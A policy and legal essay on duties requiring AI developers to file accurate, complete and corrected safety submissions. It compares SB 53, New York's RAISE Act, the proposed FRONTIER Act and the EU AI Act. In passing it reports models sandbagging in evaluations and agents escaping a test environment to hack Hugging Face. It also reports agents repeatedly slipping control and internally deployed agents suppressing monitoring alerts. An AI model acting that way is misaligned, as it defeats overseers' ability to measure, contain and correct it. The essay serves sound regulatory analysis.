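# Accuracy and completeness duties for safety submissions by AI developers

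## What AI developers report to regulators and what an accuracy duty adds

Governments regulate the most advanced AI systems largely by requiring developers to report on them. A developer tells a public authority or the public what its model can do, what harm it might cause, what safeguards it has and how much computing power was used to train it. A safety submission is any document of this kind that a developer gives a regulator or must publish by law. An accuracy duty legally requires the developer's statements in a submission to be true and not misleading. A completeness duty legally requires the developer to leave out nothing important to the regulator's decision.

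*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to implementing California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It describes the bargain behind such laws. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get the power to verify. But verification starts from the developer's own documents, and an official who reads an inaccurate or incomplete one may never learn that there was something to check.

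### Why the regulator depends on the developer

The developer holds the model, the test logs and the training records. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders often don't know what data went into training, what safety problems arose during development, or how the model did in the company's own tests. A regulator can query a released model, as any customer can, but this won't reveal whether the developer got a bad test result and then ran an easier test. Rebuilding the model to find out is unrealistic, since the same report puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The report adds that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public.

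Regulators depend almost entirely on developers for information about those internal systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose these models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. All of this information would come from the developer, so the regulator would also have more to take on trust.

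Regulators in some other industries have more information than AI regulators do. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that aviation authorities may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. They argue that officials cannot assess an AI system's risks for themselves without comparable information.

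### Safety cases, capability reports and compute declarations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. The reader is meant to assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

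In their worked sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument, based on inability, is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of a list of capability red lines. The evidence includes test results and a report by outside "red-teamers", people who attack the system to find its weaknesses. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. A typical claim in such a document might be "This model cannot give a novice enough help to carry out a serious cyberattack." No log contains that conclusion, so the regulator can judge it only from the evidence offered for it.

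A capability report is a developer's account of what a model can do, with test results and methods. It might say, to invent a typical example, that the model broke into the practice network in four of 50 attempts. Someone with the log can check that in an afternoon. Other claims are about the limits of the developer's own knowledge. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model to have crossed a danger threshold, and they applied heavier safeguards as a precaution. A developer's statement that it cannot rule something out would be false if it already had the result that settled the question.

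Accurately reported test results may still give a poor picture of what a model can do. The same report describes current methods of measuring capabilities as unreliable, and cites experiments in which models did worse under evaluation than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging. An accuracy duty can get the regulator a true record of what the developer did and found, but it doesn't improve the tests.

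A compute declaration states how much computing power a developer used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations by a computer). The European Union's *Model Documentation Form* gives 2.4×10^25 as a sample entry and asks for at least two significant figures. It also has a box for the method, because the figure may be measured or estimated. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two ways to estimate the figure, one from the hardware and one from the number of parameters in the model, each with limitations. It is therefore hard to judge whether a declared figure is accurate without knowing how the developer arrived at it.

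These documents build on one another. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues includes a compute figure of 10^26 FLOP in its scope and an evaluation report, effectively a capability report, in its evidence. An error in either carries over into the safety case, where it is harder to see.

### Four duties and a missing test

Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. The model stays below the danger threshold on nine, but on the tenth it breaks into a simulated power company. The developer files a report that describes only the first nine tests, gives the correct figures for each, and ends with the sentence "The model passed every test described above." Every sentence in the report is true, but the regulator comes away believing that the model can't carry out an attack like the one in the tenth test.

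A duty to submit gives the regulator no ground for complaint here. The developer filed the document, on time and in the right form.

A ban on false statements alone does not help either, since none of the statements is false. An accuracy duty therefore needs the words "and not misleading", so that it covers the impression the whole submission gives and not just each sentence. The regulator would then have a good argument but could still lose, because the developer will answer that it never claimed to have run only nine.

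Under a completeness duty, the developer can't give that answer, because it had the tenth result, the result mattered to the decision, and the report omits it. No one has to work out what a reasonable reader would have inferred. The duty also covers more than a ban on misleading statements does. A report that said "we ran ten tests and report nine of them here" would mislead nobody but would still be incomplete. A report can also be complete but inaccurate, for example if it lists all ten tests but wrongly records the tenth as a pass.

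European law already treats inaccuracy and incompleteness differently in places. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office can send a company a simple request for information about certain AI systems. The company is free to ignore the request, but if it replies, it risks a fine for incorrect or misleading answers. If the Office requests the information by formal decision, the company can also be fined for incomplete answers. This approach implies that anyone who volunteers information may choose how much to disclose, as long as they do not deceive.

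The correction duty requires a developer to tell the regulator when an earlier submission proves wrong or out of date. For example, a developer might report all ten results in March, and in June an engineer might find that the scoring script for the fourth test had counted break-ins as failures. Or the March report might have been right, but the developer has since trained the model further. In both cases the regulator is relying on a document that the developer now knows is unreliable. Buhl and colleagues' sketch addresses part of this problem by including a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling, and for some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

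Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to keeping their model documentation up to date and should store it for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But the AI Office receives the *Model Documentation Form* only on request, so a developer could update its own version while the Office kept using the copy it received last year.

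### Materiality, fault and certification

A single model may go through thousands of test runs, most of them of no interest to anyone, and a duty to submit them all would hide the tenth test as effectively as leaving it out. The duty is therefore limited to material information, which is information capable of influencing the regulator's decision. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since the regulator need not show that it would have decided differently. The break-in at the simulated power company is clearly material, while a failed test of whether the model can write a sonnet is not. A test that the developer abandoned halfway is harder to classify, and whether it is material probably depends on what the first half showed.

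*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "defeaters" for reasons to doubt a claim, and in safety cases these tend to be material. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as the tenth test. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the faulty scoring script. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the results may be correct but come from a version of the model with safeguards that a thief could strip out. A developer that knows of a serious defeater and omits it has almost certainly omitted something material. The list of reportable matters in Kolt and colleagues similarly includes the items that a developer seeking a flattering report would drop first: near misses, and the circumstances in which internal safety procedures did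 not work or the company did not adopt them.

A fault standard is the state of mind needed for a breach. There are three: none at all (strict liability), carelessness, and knowledge. The missing test could have gone missing in several ways:

- A software fault dropped the last row of the results table, and a careful reviewer would not have noticed.
- A compliance manager compiled the report from one folder and never asked whether there were other results.
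- A vice-president read the tenth result and told staff to leave it out.

Under strict liability, the developer is in breach in every case. Under a carelessness standard it is not in breach for the software fault, and under a knowledge standard it is in breach only in the case of the vice-president. The argument for strict liability is that the regulator is equally misinformed each time, but a developer that fears punishment for honest mistakes may write less and hedge more. A knowledge standard, however, favours companies whose managers deliberately avoid asking.

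Drafters can soften strict liability with a good-faith exception, which excuses a wrong statement if the developer made it honestly and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This comes close to a carelessness standard. The main difference is often who has the burden of proof, because a developer relying on an exception will usually have to show that it qualifies.

Certification is a signed statement by a named person that a submission is accurate and complete. It does not change what the submission must contain, but a manager who has to sign is more likely to ask for the full list of tests first, which makes the compliance manager's mistake much less likely. Certification therefore does little if the signer has no access to the logs.

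### Who files, and who reads

These duties apply to few companies, which lawmakers select by the computing power behind their models, by revenue, or by both. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, gives California's threshold as 10^26 FLOP, with stricter requirements for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year. The EU's threshold for its safety requirements is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would add an alternative test of more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

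The models above these thresholds are hard to count. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, relies on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models over 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The three came from xAI and OpenAI, yet Kodama and Chen also name Google and Anthropic among the developers that the Californian and European rules govern. The most likely explanation is that outside estimates miss models whose developers don't disclose their training compute.

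Under a compute threshold, the compute figure a developer declares also helps determine whether it has to report at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that a regulator needs facts about compute, capabilities and use to establish that a company falls under its authority, but has no power to demand those facts until it has done so. A developer that understates its compute can fall outside the regime altogether. Revenue is easier to check because auditors already review company accounts.

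Some submissions are public. The main example is the safety framework, a company-wide plan for managing severe risks, which developers may publish with commercially sensitive parts removed. Other submissions go only to officials. Large developers in California send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU form is covered by confidentiality rules, and the AI Office receives the compute figure to two significant figures, while national authorities receive only its order of magnitude. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar split, in which only governments would receive details of development, while information on risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own.

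An accuracy duty matters more when fewer people can check what a developer says. Rivals, academics and former employees can contradict a published claim, and a visible redaction at least shows them where to ask questions. A confidential submission may have only a handful of official readers, and probably nobody else outside the developer's staff could notice that a test is missing.

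## Deciding whether a special duty is needed

American law already punishes many false statements by companies in any industry. Before adding a special duty for AI developers, a lawmaker would want to know whether developers' safety reports have problems in practice and whether general laws would address them. The evidence so far is mostly allegations. A watchdog group and several state attorneys general have accused developers of late, missing or misleading reports, and the developers have often answered that their critics misread the rules.

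### Missing risk tiers and a disputed safeguard

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The developer decides most of what the framework promises. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company undertook to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and then give it a risk tier from one to three in each category, with different safeguards for each tier.

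In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had since released three models without assigning any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini found no mention of the tiers in the models' system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its releases. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI's web page introducing the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control among the risks the new document covers.

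Anyone can check that the system cards omit the tiers. It is less clear whether this breaks the law, because OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and the parties could dispute whether it had promised to publish them. The Midas Project alleges an omission, not a false test result, so a ban on false statements would hardly help unless OpenAI's claim to be in compliance were itself false. A completeness duty would easily cover the missing tiers if the required contents included them.

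The Midas Project had already complained in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI answered that a model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), and that Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

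According to The Midas Project (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*), OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the Codex safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Without a robust evaluation, a developer can truthfully write that a model "did not demonstrate" autonomy while telling the reader very little.

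This complaint is closer to an allegation of falsehood than the one about Astra. Someone who read only the introduction could get the wrong idea, so a regulator could argue that the report was misleading. The regulator would probably lose, because OpenAI put the caveat in the same document. The main dispute is about what OpenAI had promised to do, which a duty to report accurately would not settle.

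### Late and contested reports from Google and xAI

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's name for a system card). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

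Google's first answer was false if that inference is right, and true but incomplete, because it left out the additional evaluations, if the inference is wrong. The evidence is mainly timing, and the public cannot settle the question without Google's records.

The delay at xAI is easier to establish. In February 2025 the company published a draft safety framework that was mostly placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself under commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In it, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher finds this unconvincing, but the complaint depends on the score being accurate. If the score had been false or missing,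 outsiders would have had much less to object to.

### Why so few proven falsehoods?

Most of these cases were discovered when someone compared public documents or noticed that one was missing. Such checks can find late frameworks and absent risk tiers, but they would not reveal that a developer ran a test ten times and reported only the best result. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The small number of proven falsehoods is therefore only weak evidence that developers report honestly.

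There is better evidence about motive. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has explained why the company later dropped its binding commitments. Under them, he says, a finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. In a passage quoted by Gallagher, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But many people regard Anthropic as unusually careful, and the same incentive would apply to any developer whose own test results could delay a launch.

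### California's case against OpenAI

The most serious accusation of misleading statements comes from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

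The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigators. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company then refused to give details of all these incidents, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, some public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK) cautions that the figure is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

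OpenAI rejects this account. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the Associated Press quotes company spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

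The state brings claims under its general unfair competition law and for public nuisance. SB 53's incident reporting rules did not help much. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack to have met the law's reporting threshold. An accuracy duty attached to a report would have made no difference if no report was due.

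### What general law already covers

No single federal law governs what AI developers must disclose. A Reuters explainer published by CNA in September 2026 concludes that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors. But a developer that does make a statement may be subject to the federal false-statements offence, consumer protection law or securities law. The developer that left its tenth cyberattack test out of its report is a useful example for checking what each of these covers.

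**The false-statements offence.** Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, even in an unsworn, voluntary statement. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The statement must be material, but no official has to have believed it. Prosecutors must also prove that the speaker acted knowingly and wilfully, so a vice-president who orders staff to record a failed test as a pass could be convicted, but a compliance manager who carelessly copies the wrong table has committed no crime under this section.

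Section 1001 also covers a person who conceals a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out concealment convictions against a former government official because no clear rule had required him to disclose the information. The developer with the missing tenth test could likewise argue that no clear rule required it to disclose that test, and that each sentence in its report was true.

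If Congress passed a completeness duty for reports to a federal agency, it would supply the legal duty that prosecutors now lack, and a deliberate omission could become a crime under section 1001 without a new offence. A state law would not usually have that effect, because a report sent only to a California state office is not ordinarily a federal matter. California would have to rely on its own laws.

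**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC need not prove intent, so this law is much easier to use against a careless company than section 1001. According to CNA, it could apply to a developer that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about safeguards.

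Half-truths count as deception under this law, but pure silence usually doesn't. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC held that a manufacturer had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers adequately that fuel could spurt from its tractors. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Silence about a dangerous test result may not meet that standard if no one has been hurt yet.

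The larger difficulty is that consumer protection laws give the least help with confidential submissions to a regulator, which no consumer reads. If the developer publishes its report on nine tests, a customer might rely on it, and the FTC has a case to argue. State laws have a similar focus on consumers. Florida's attorney general, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings, but the people he says it deceived are Floridians who used the product. The ABA Journal, in *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, lists fraudulent misrepresentation and breach of the state's deceptive practices act among the claims. California likewise alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public.

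Securities fraud law applies only when the people deceived are investors. The main anti-fraud provision, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, covers false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. The misstated or omitted fact must be one that a reasonable investor would consider important, and the company must have meant to deceive or, in most courts, have been severely reckless. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not breach the part of the rule that deals with misleading statements, even when another regulation required the company to speak.

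The law is stricter for a company selling shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if the company's registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one it was required to include. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. AI developers are starting to come within this rule. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by a group of campaigning organisations against five developers, cites Anthropic's amended registration statement of November 2026. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned investors that harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

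Still, investors and safety regulators want to know different things. A model that breaks into a simulated power company would alarm a safety official, while an investor might see it as a valuable security product. A securities case can also begin only after someone discovers an omission, which may be long after the safety regulator has made its decision.

General law deals fairly well with deliberate lies to federal officials and with misleading claims that customers or investors rely on, but poorly with careless errors in confidential reports and silence towards a regulator. A special accuracy duty would partly duplicate existing law at the federal level, though it could add liability for carelessness. The case for completeness and correction duties is stronger, because little in general law requires developers to give a safety regulator complete information or correct what they have already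 submitted.

### Would developers simply say less?

When SB 53 passed in September 2025, some observers worried that its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would discourage companies from discussing the subject. A company can't make a false statement about something it never discusses, so if honest discussion carries a legal risk, lawyers will recommend silence. Silence would defeat much of the law's purpose, since *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy.

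The law's defenders replied that developers can't avoid the subject altogether, because SB 53 also obliges them to publish frameworks and reports. This is a good answer for the documents the law requires, but not for interviews and blog posts, where a developer may still say nothing. It also doesn't work very well if a required document can be almost empty.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that this last problem is real. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic was probably responding to the duty to follow whatever it publishes rather than to the ban on false statements, but both create the same incentive. *California’s “Transparency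 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, similarly concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent".

The remedy is to prescribe what a submission must contain. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California released recommendations that go further. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout development. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued against this kind of prescription, saying that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

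Ball's argument is strongest against rules on how safe a model must be or which tests a developer must run. It is much weaker against a rule requiring developers to list every test they ran in a given category, with the results. That rule would not go out of date when the tests changed, and it would have exposed the missing tenth test.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, but stricter with laws that make them state an opinion.

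Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California should worry anyone drafting a safety case requirement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a state law that made online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. It objected that companies would have to give opinions on a contested subject, and it was not persuaded by the state's point that the reports would be confidential. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably could not make social media companies report on how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

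A safety case also contains opinions, chiefly that the system is safe enough, so a developer could argue that California may not compel it to write one. The state would reply that the 2024 cases concerned controversial speech by internet users, whereas a safety case concerns the hazards of a product. Drug companies have long had to submit evidence of safety before they may sell a medicine. The state's argument seems stronger, but it is hard to predict how the court would rule.

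The objection is weaker against a duty to be accurate, which penalises false statements without making anyone speak. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court justices who struck down a ban on lying about military medals distinguished that ban from the offence of lying to federal officials. A duty to be complete does compel speech, so it is safest when it applies to facts, such as the tests a developer ran, their results, and the computing power it used.

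### Defensive reports

Legal risk also affects how people write. If an engineer's frank assessment may later appear in a lawsuit, a lawyer will edit it, and the regulator may receive 200 pages of qualifications with the important sentence in the middle. This problem is worst when time is short. Under SB 53, as Fortune reported in August 2026, developers generally have 15 days to report a loss of control that causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Someone who writes a report within 24 hours will get things wrong. If every mistake brings a penalty, developers will put as little as possible in the first report.

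A good-faith exception, combined with a correction duty, deals with most of this. The developer says what it knows on the first day, labels it as provisional, and corrects it later without penalty. This doesn't address the lawyers' more general caution, but developers already have reason to be cautious. California relies in its suit on OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press reports that these include OpenAI's announcement that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts. The organisations suing the five developers quote years of candid warnings by the developers' chief executives, including an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there is a roughly 25% chance the future of AI goes very badly.

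In both suits, the plaintiffs are using honest statements as evidence against the companies that made them, which gives companies a good reason to keep quiet under current law. A completeness duty might even help, because a frank developer now gives its opponents material that a secretive rival withholds, and it would lose that disadvantage if both had to report the same facts.

### The burden on smaller firms

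Business groups raised the question of cost while SB 53 was before the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations as opposed unless the bill was amended. Anthropic supported it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics were concerned about unduly burdensome requirements that might inhibit innovation.

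These duties would mostly spare start-ups, because SB 53 requires published safety frameworks only from developers above its $500 million revenue threshold, and a company of that size can afford to check its own reports. An accuracy duty adds little to the cost of a document that the developer has to write anyway. A completeness duty costs more, because someone has to search the company's records for tests that the report's writers didn't know about. This might take a few days for a developer with well-organised logs and would cost more for one with badly organised logs, whose reports are also the most likely to be missing something.

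The support of large companies doesn't prove that the burden is small. In August 2026 OpenAI called for rules that go beyond reporting, according to Fortune, and an established company may welcome costs that its challengers would struggle to pay. Lawmakers who extend these duties below the revenue threshold should therefore start with a short list of required facts and leave the full safety case to the largest developers. Small firms that supply tests or data to a large developer may still feel the effects, because the developer will probably ask them to vouch for their work.

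## What AI laws and bills already require

California and the European Union already penalise AI developers for some inaccurate safety submissions, and New York will start doing so in January 2027. California's rule is in SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and the EU's rules are in its AI Act. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the leading proposal there is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

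Under that bill, frontier developers would publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the Department of Commerce about serious incidents. Large developers would also register with the department and send it a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private assessor, and then send the department a "post-assessment report" on what the IVO found. The bill's truthfulness rules vary by document, and some documents are not covered by any.

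| Law and document | Omissions | Fault standard | Exception | Correction | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: any statement about catastrophic risk or, from large developers, about following their own framework | Only if the statement is misleading as a result | None stated | Good faith and reasonable | Optional for incident reports | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
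| FRONTIER Act: public transparency report | Only if the report conveys a "false impression" | Knowledge | Good faith and reasonable | New report if the model changes substantially | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act: confidential quarterly summaries and incident reports | No truthfulness rule | No truthfulness rule | None | Optional for incident reports | $1 million per violation per day, clearly for failing to file, doubtfully for filing something false |
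| FRONTIER Act: registration statement | Not mentioned | None (strict liability) | None | Renewal on any material change | $10,000 per day |
| FRONTIER Act: post-assessment report | Yes, if material | None stated | None | The IVO must report errors within seven days | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101: replies to the Commission about general-purpose models | Yes | Intention or negligence | None | Developers must keep technical documentation up to date | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
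| EU AI Act, Article 99: replies to national authorities and certifying bodies | Yes | None stated, but fault affects the size of the fine | None | None stated | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |

### California's broad clause

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its own safety framework. The clause applies to statements in any document, including a system card or a confidential summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services, and on its face it also covers a blog post or an interview.

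SB 53's clause covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A false claim about a model's usefulness for petty fraud is outside the clause. A false compute figure may be outside it too, since a claim to have used 9×10^25 operations, just under the law's threshold, is not obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to declare a figure. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. The EU's AI Act is better on this point because Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold for the Act's strictest rules.

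SB 53 does not mention omissions, so a regulator would have to rely on the word "misleading" and on a separate penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". A large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If a developer ran ten cyberattack tests and reported only the nine its model passed, California would argue that leaving out the only bad result made the summary misleading. The developer would reply that every summary leaves things out. California should win that case, but it would be much harder to win if the developer had run 40 tests and left out three ambiguous results.

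The clause does not require proof of intent, but it exempts a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer has a defence if a software fault dropped the tenth result and a careful reviewer would have missed the error. If a compliance manager never asked whether there were other results, the developer was honest but probably not reasonable, and it is liable.

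The good-faith exemption was added after the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first approved the bill by ten votes to none. The committee's second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the amendments made since that vote to meet opponents' concerns. Besides adding the exemption, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and replaced public disclosure of the risks from internal models with confidential summaries to the state. The last two changes probably matter more for accuracy than the exemption does, because a careless developer is still liable but fewer people can catch its mistakes.

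SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty applies only to large ones. A smaller developer that lies about this risk breaks SB 53 but owes no penalty under it. The attorney general might still be able to sue under California's unfair competition law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

SB 53 imposes no real duty to correct earlier submissions. A developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may file an amended report", and the quarterly summaries come with written updates "as appropriate". A developer that discovers in June that its March summary was wrong could argue that the summary was honest and reasonable when written, and that the developer has said nothing since.

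### New York's retreat

New York similarly softened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in their safety documents. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. According to her announcement, the attorney general may sue large developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

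Both states therefore cut their maximum fine to a tenth of the original figure, though New York fines repeat offenders more. New York's original text also shows that a law can cover omissions in two words.

### The EU's duty to answer completely

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a general-purpose model developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who give such answers intentionally or negligently up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101.

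The word "incomplete" creates a real duty of completeness, but its scope depends on what the Commission requests. A developer asked for every evaluation of a model's cyberattack capability since January must hand over all of them, while a developer asked for an overview of safety testing can send only an overview. Officials therefore have to ask broad questions to obtain tests they don't know about, and developers will complain, with some justification, that broad questions take a lot of work to answer.

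A model developer must answer an Article 91 request, whereas a company can decline to answer the Commission's simple requests about certain AI systems. Lawyers may send the information on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible if it is inaccurate or incomplete.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act also penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk AI products. The maximum fine is only 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The article does not specify whether a violation requires fault, but authorities consider intention or negligence when setting the fine.

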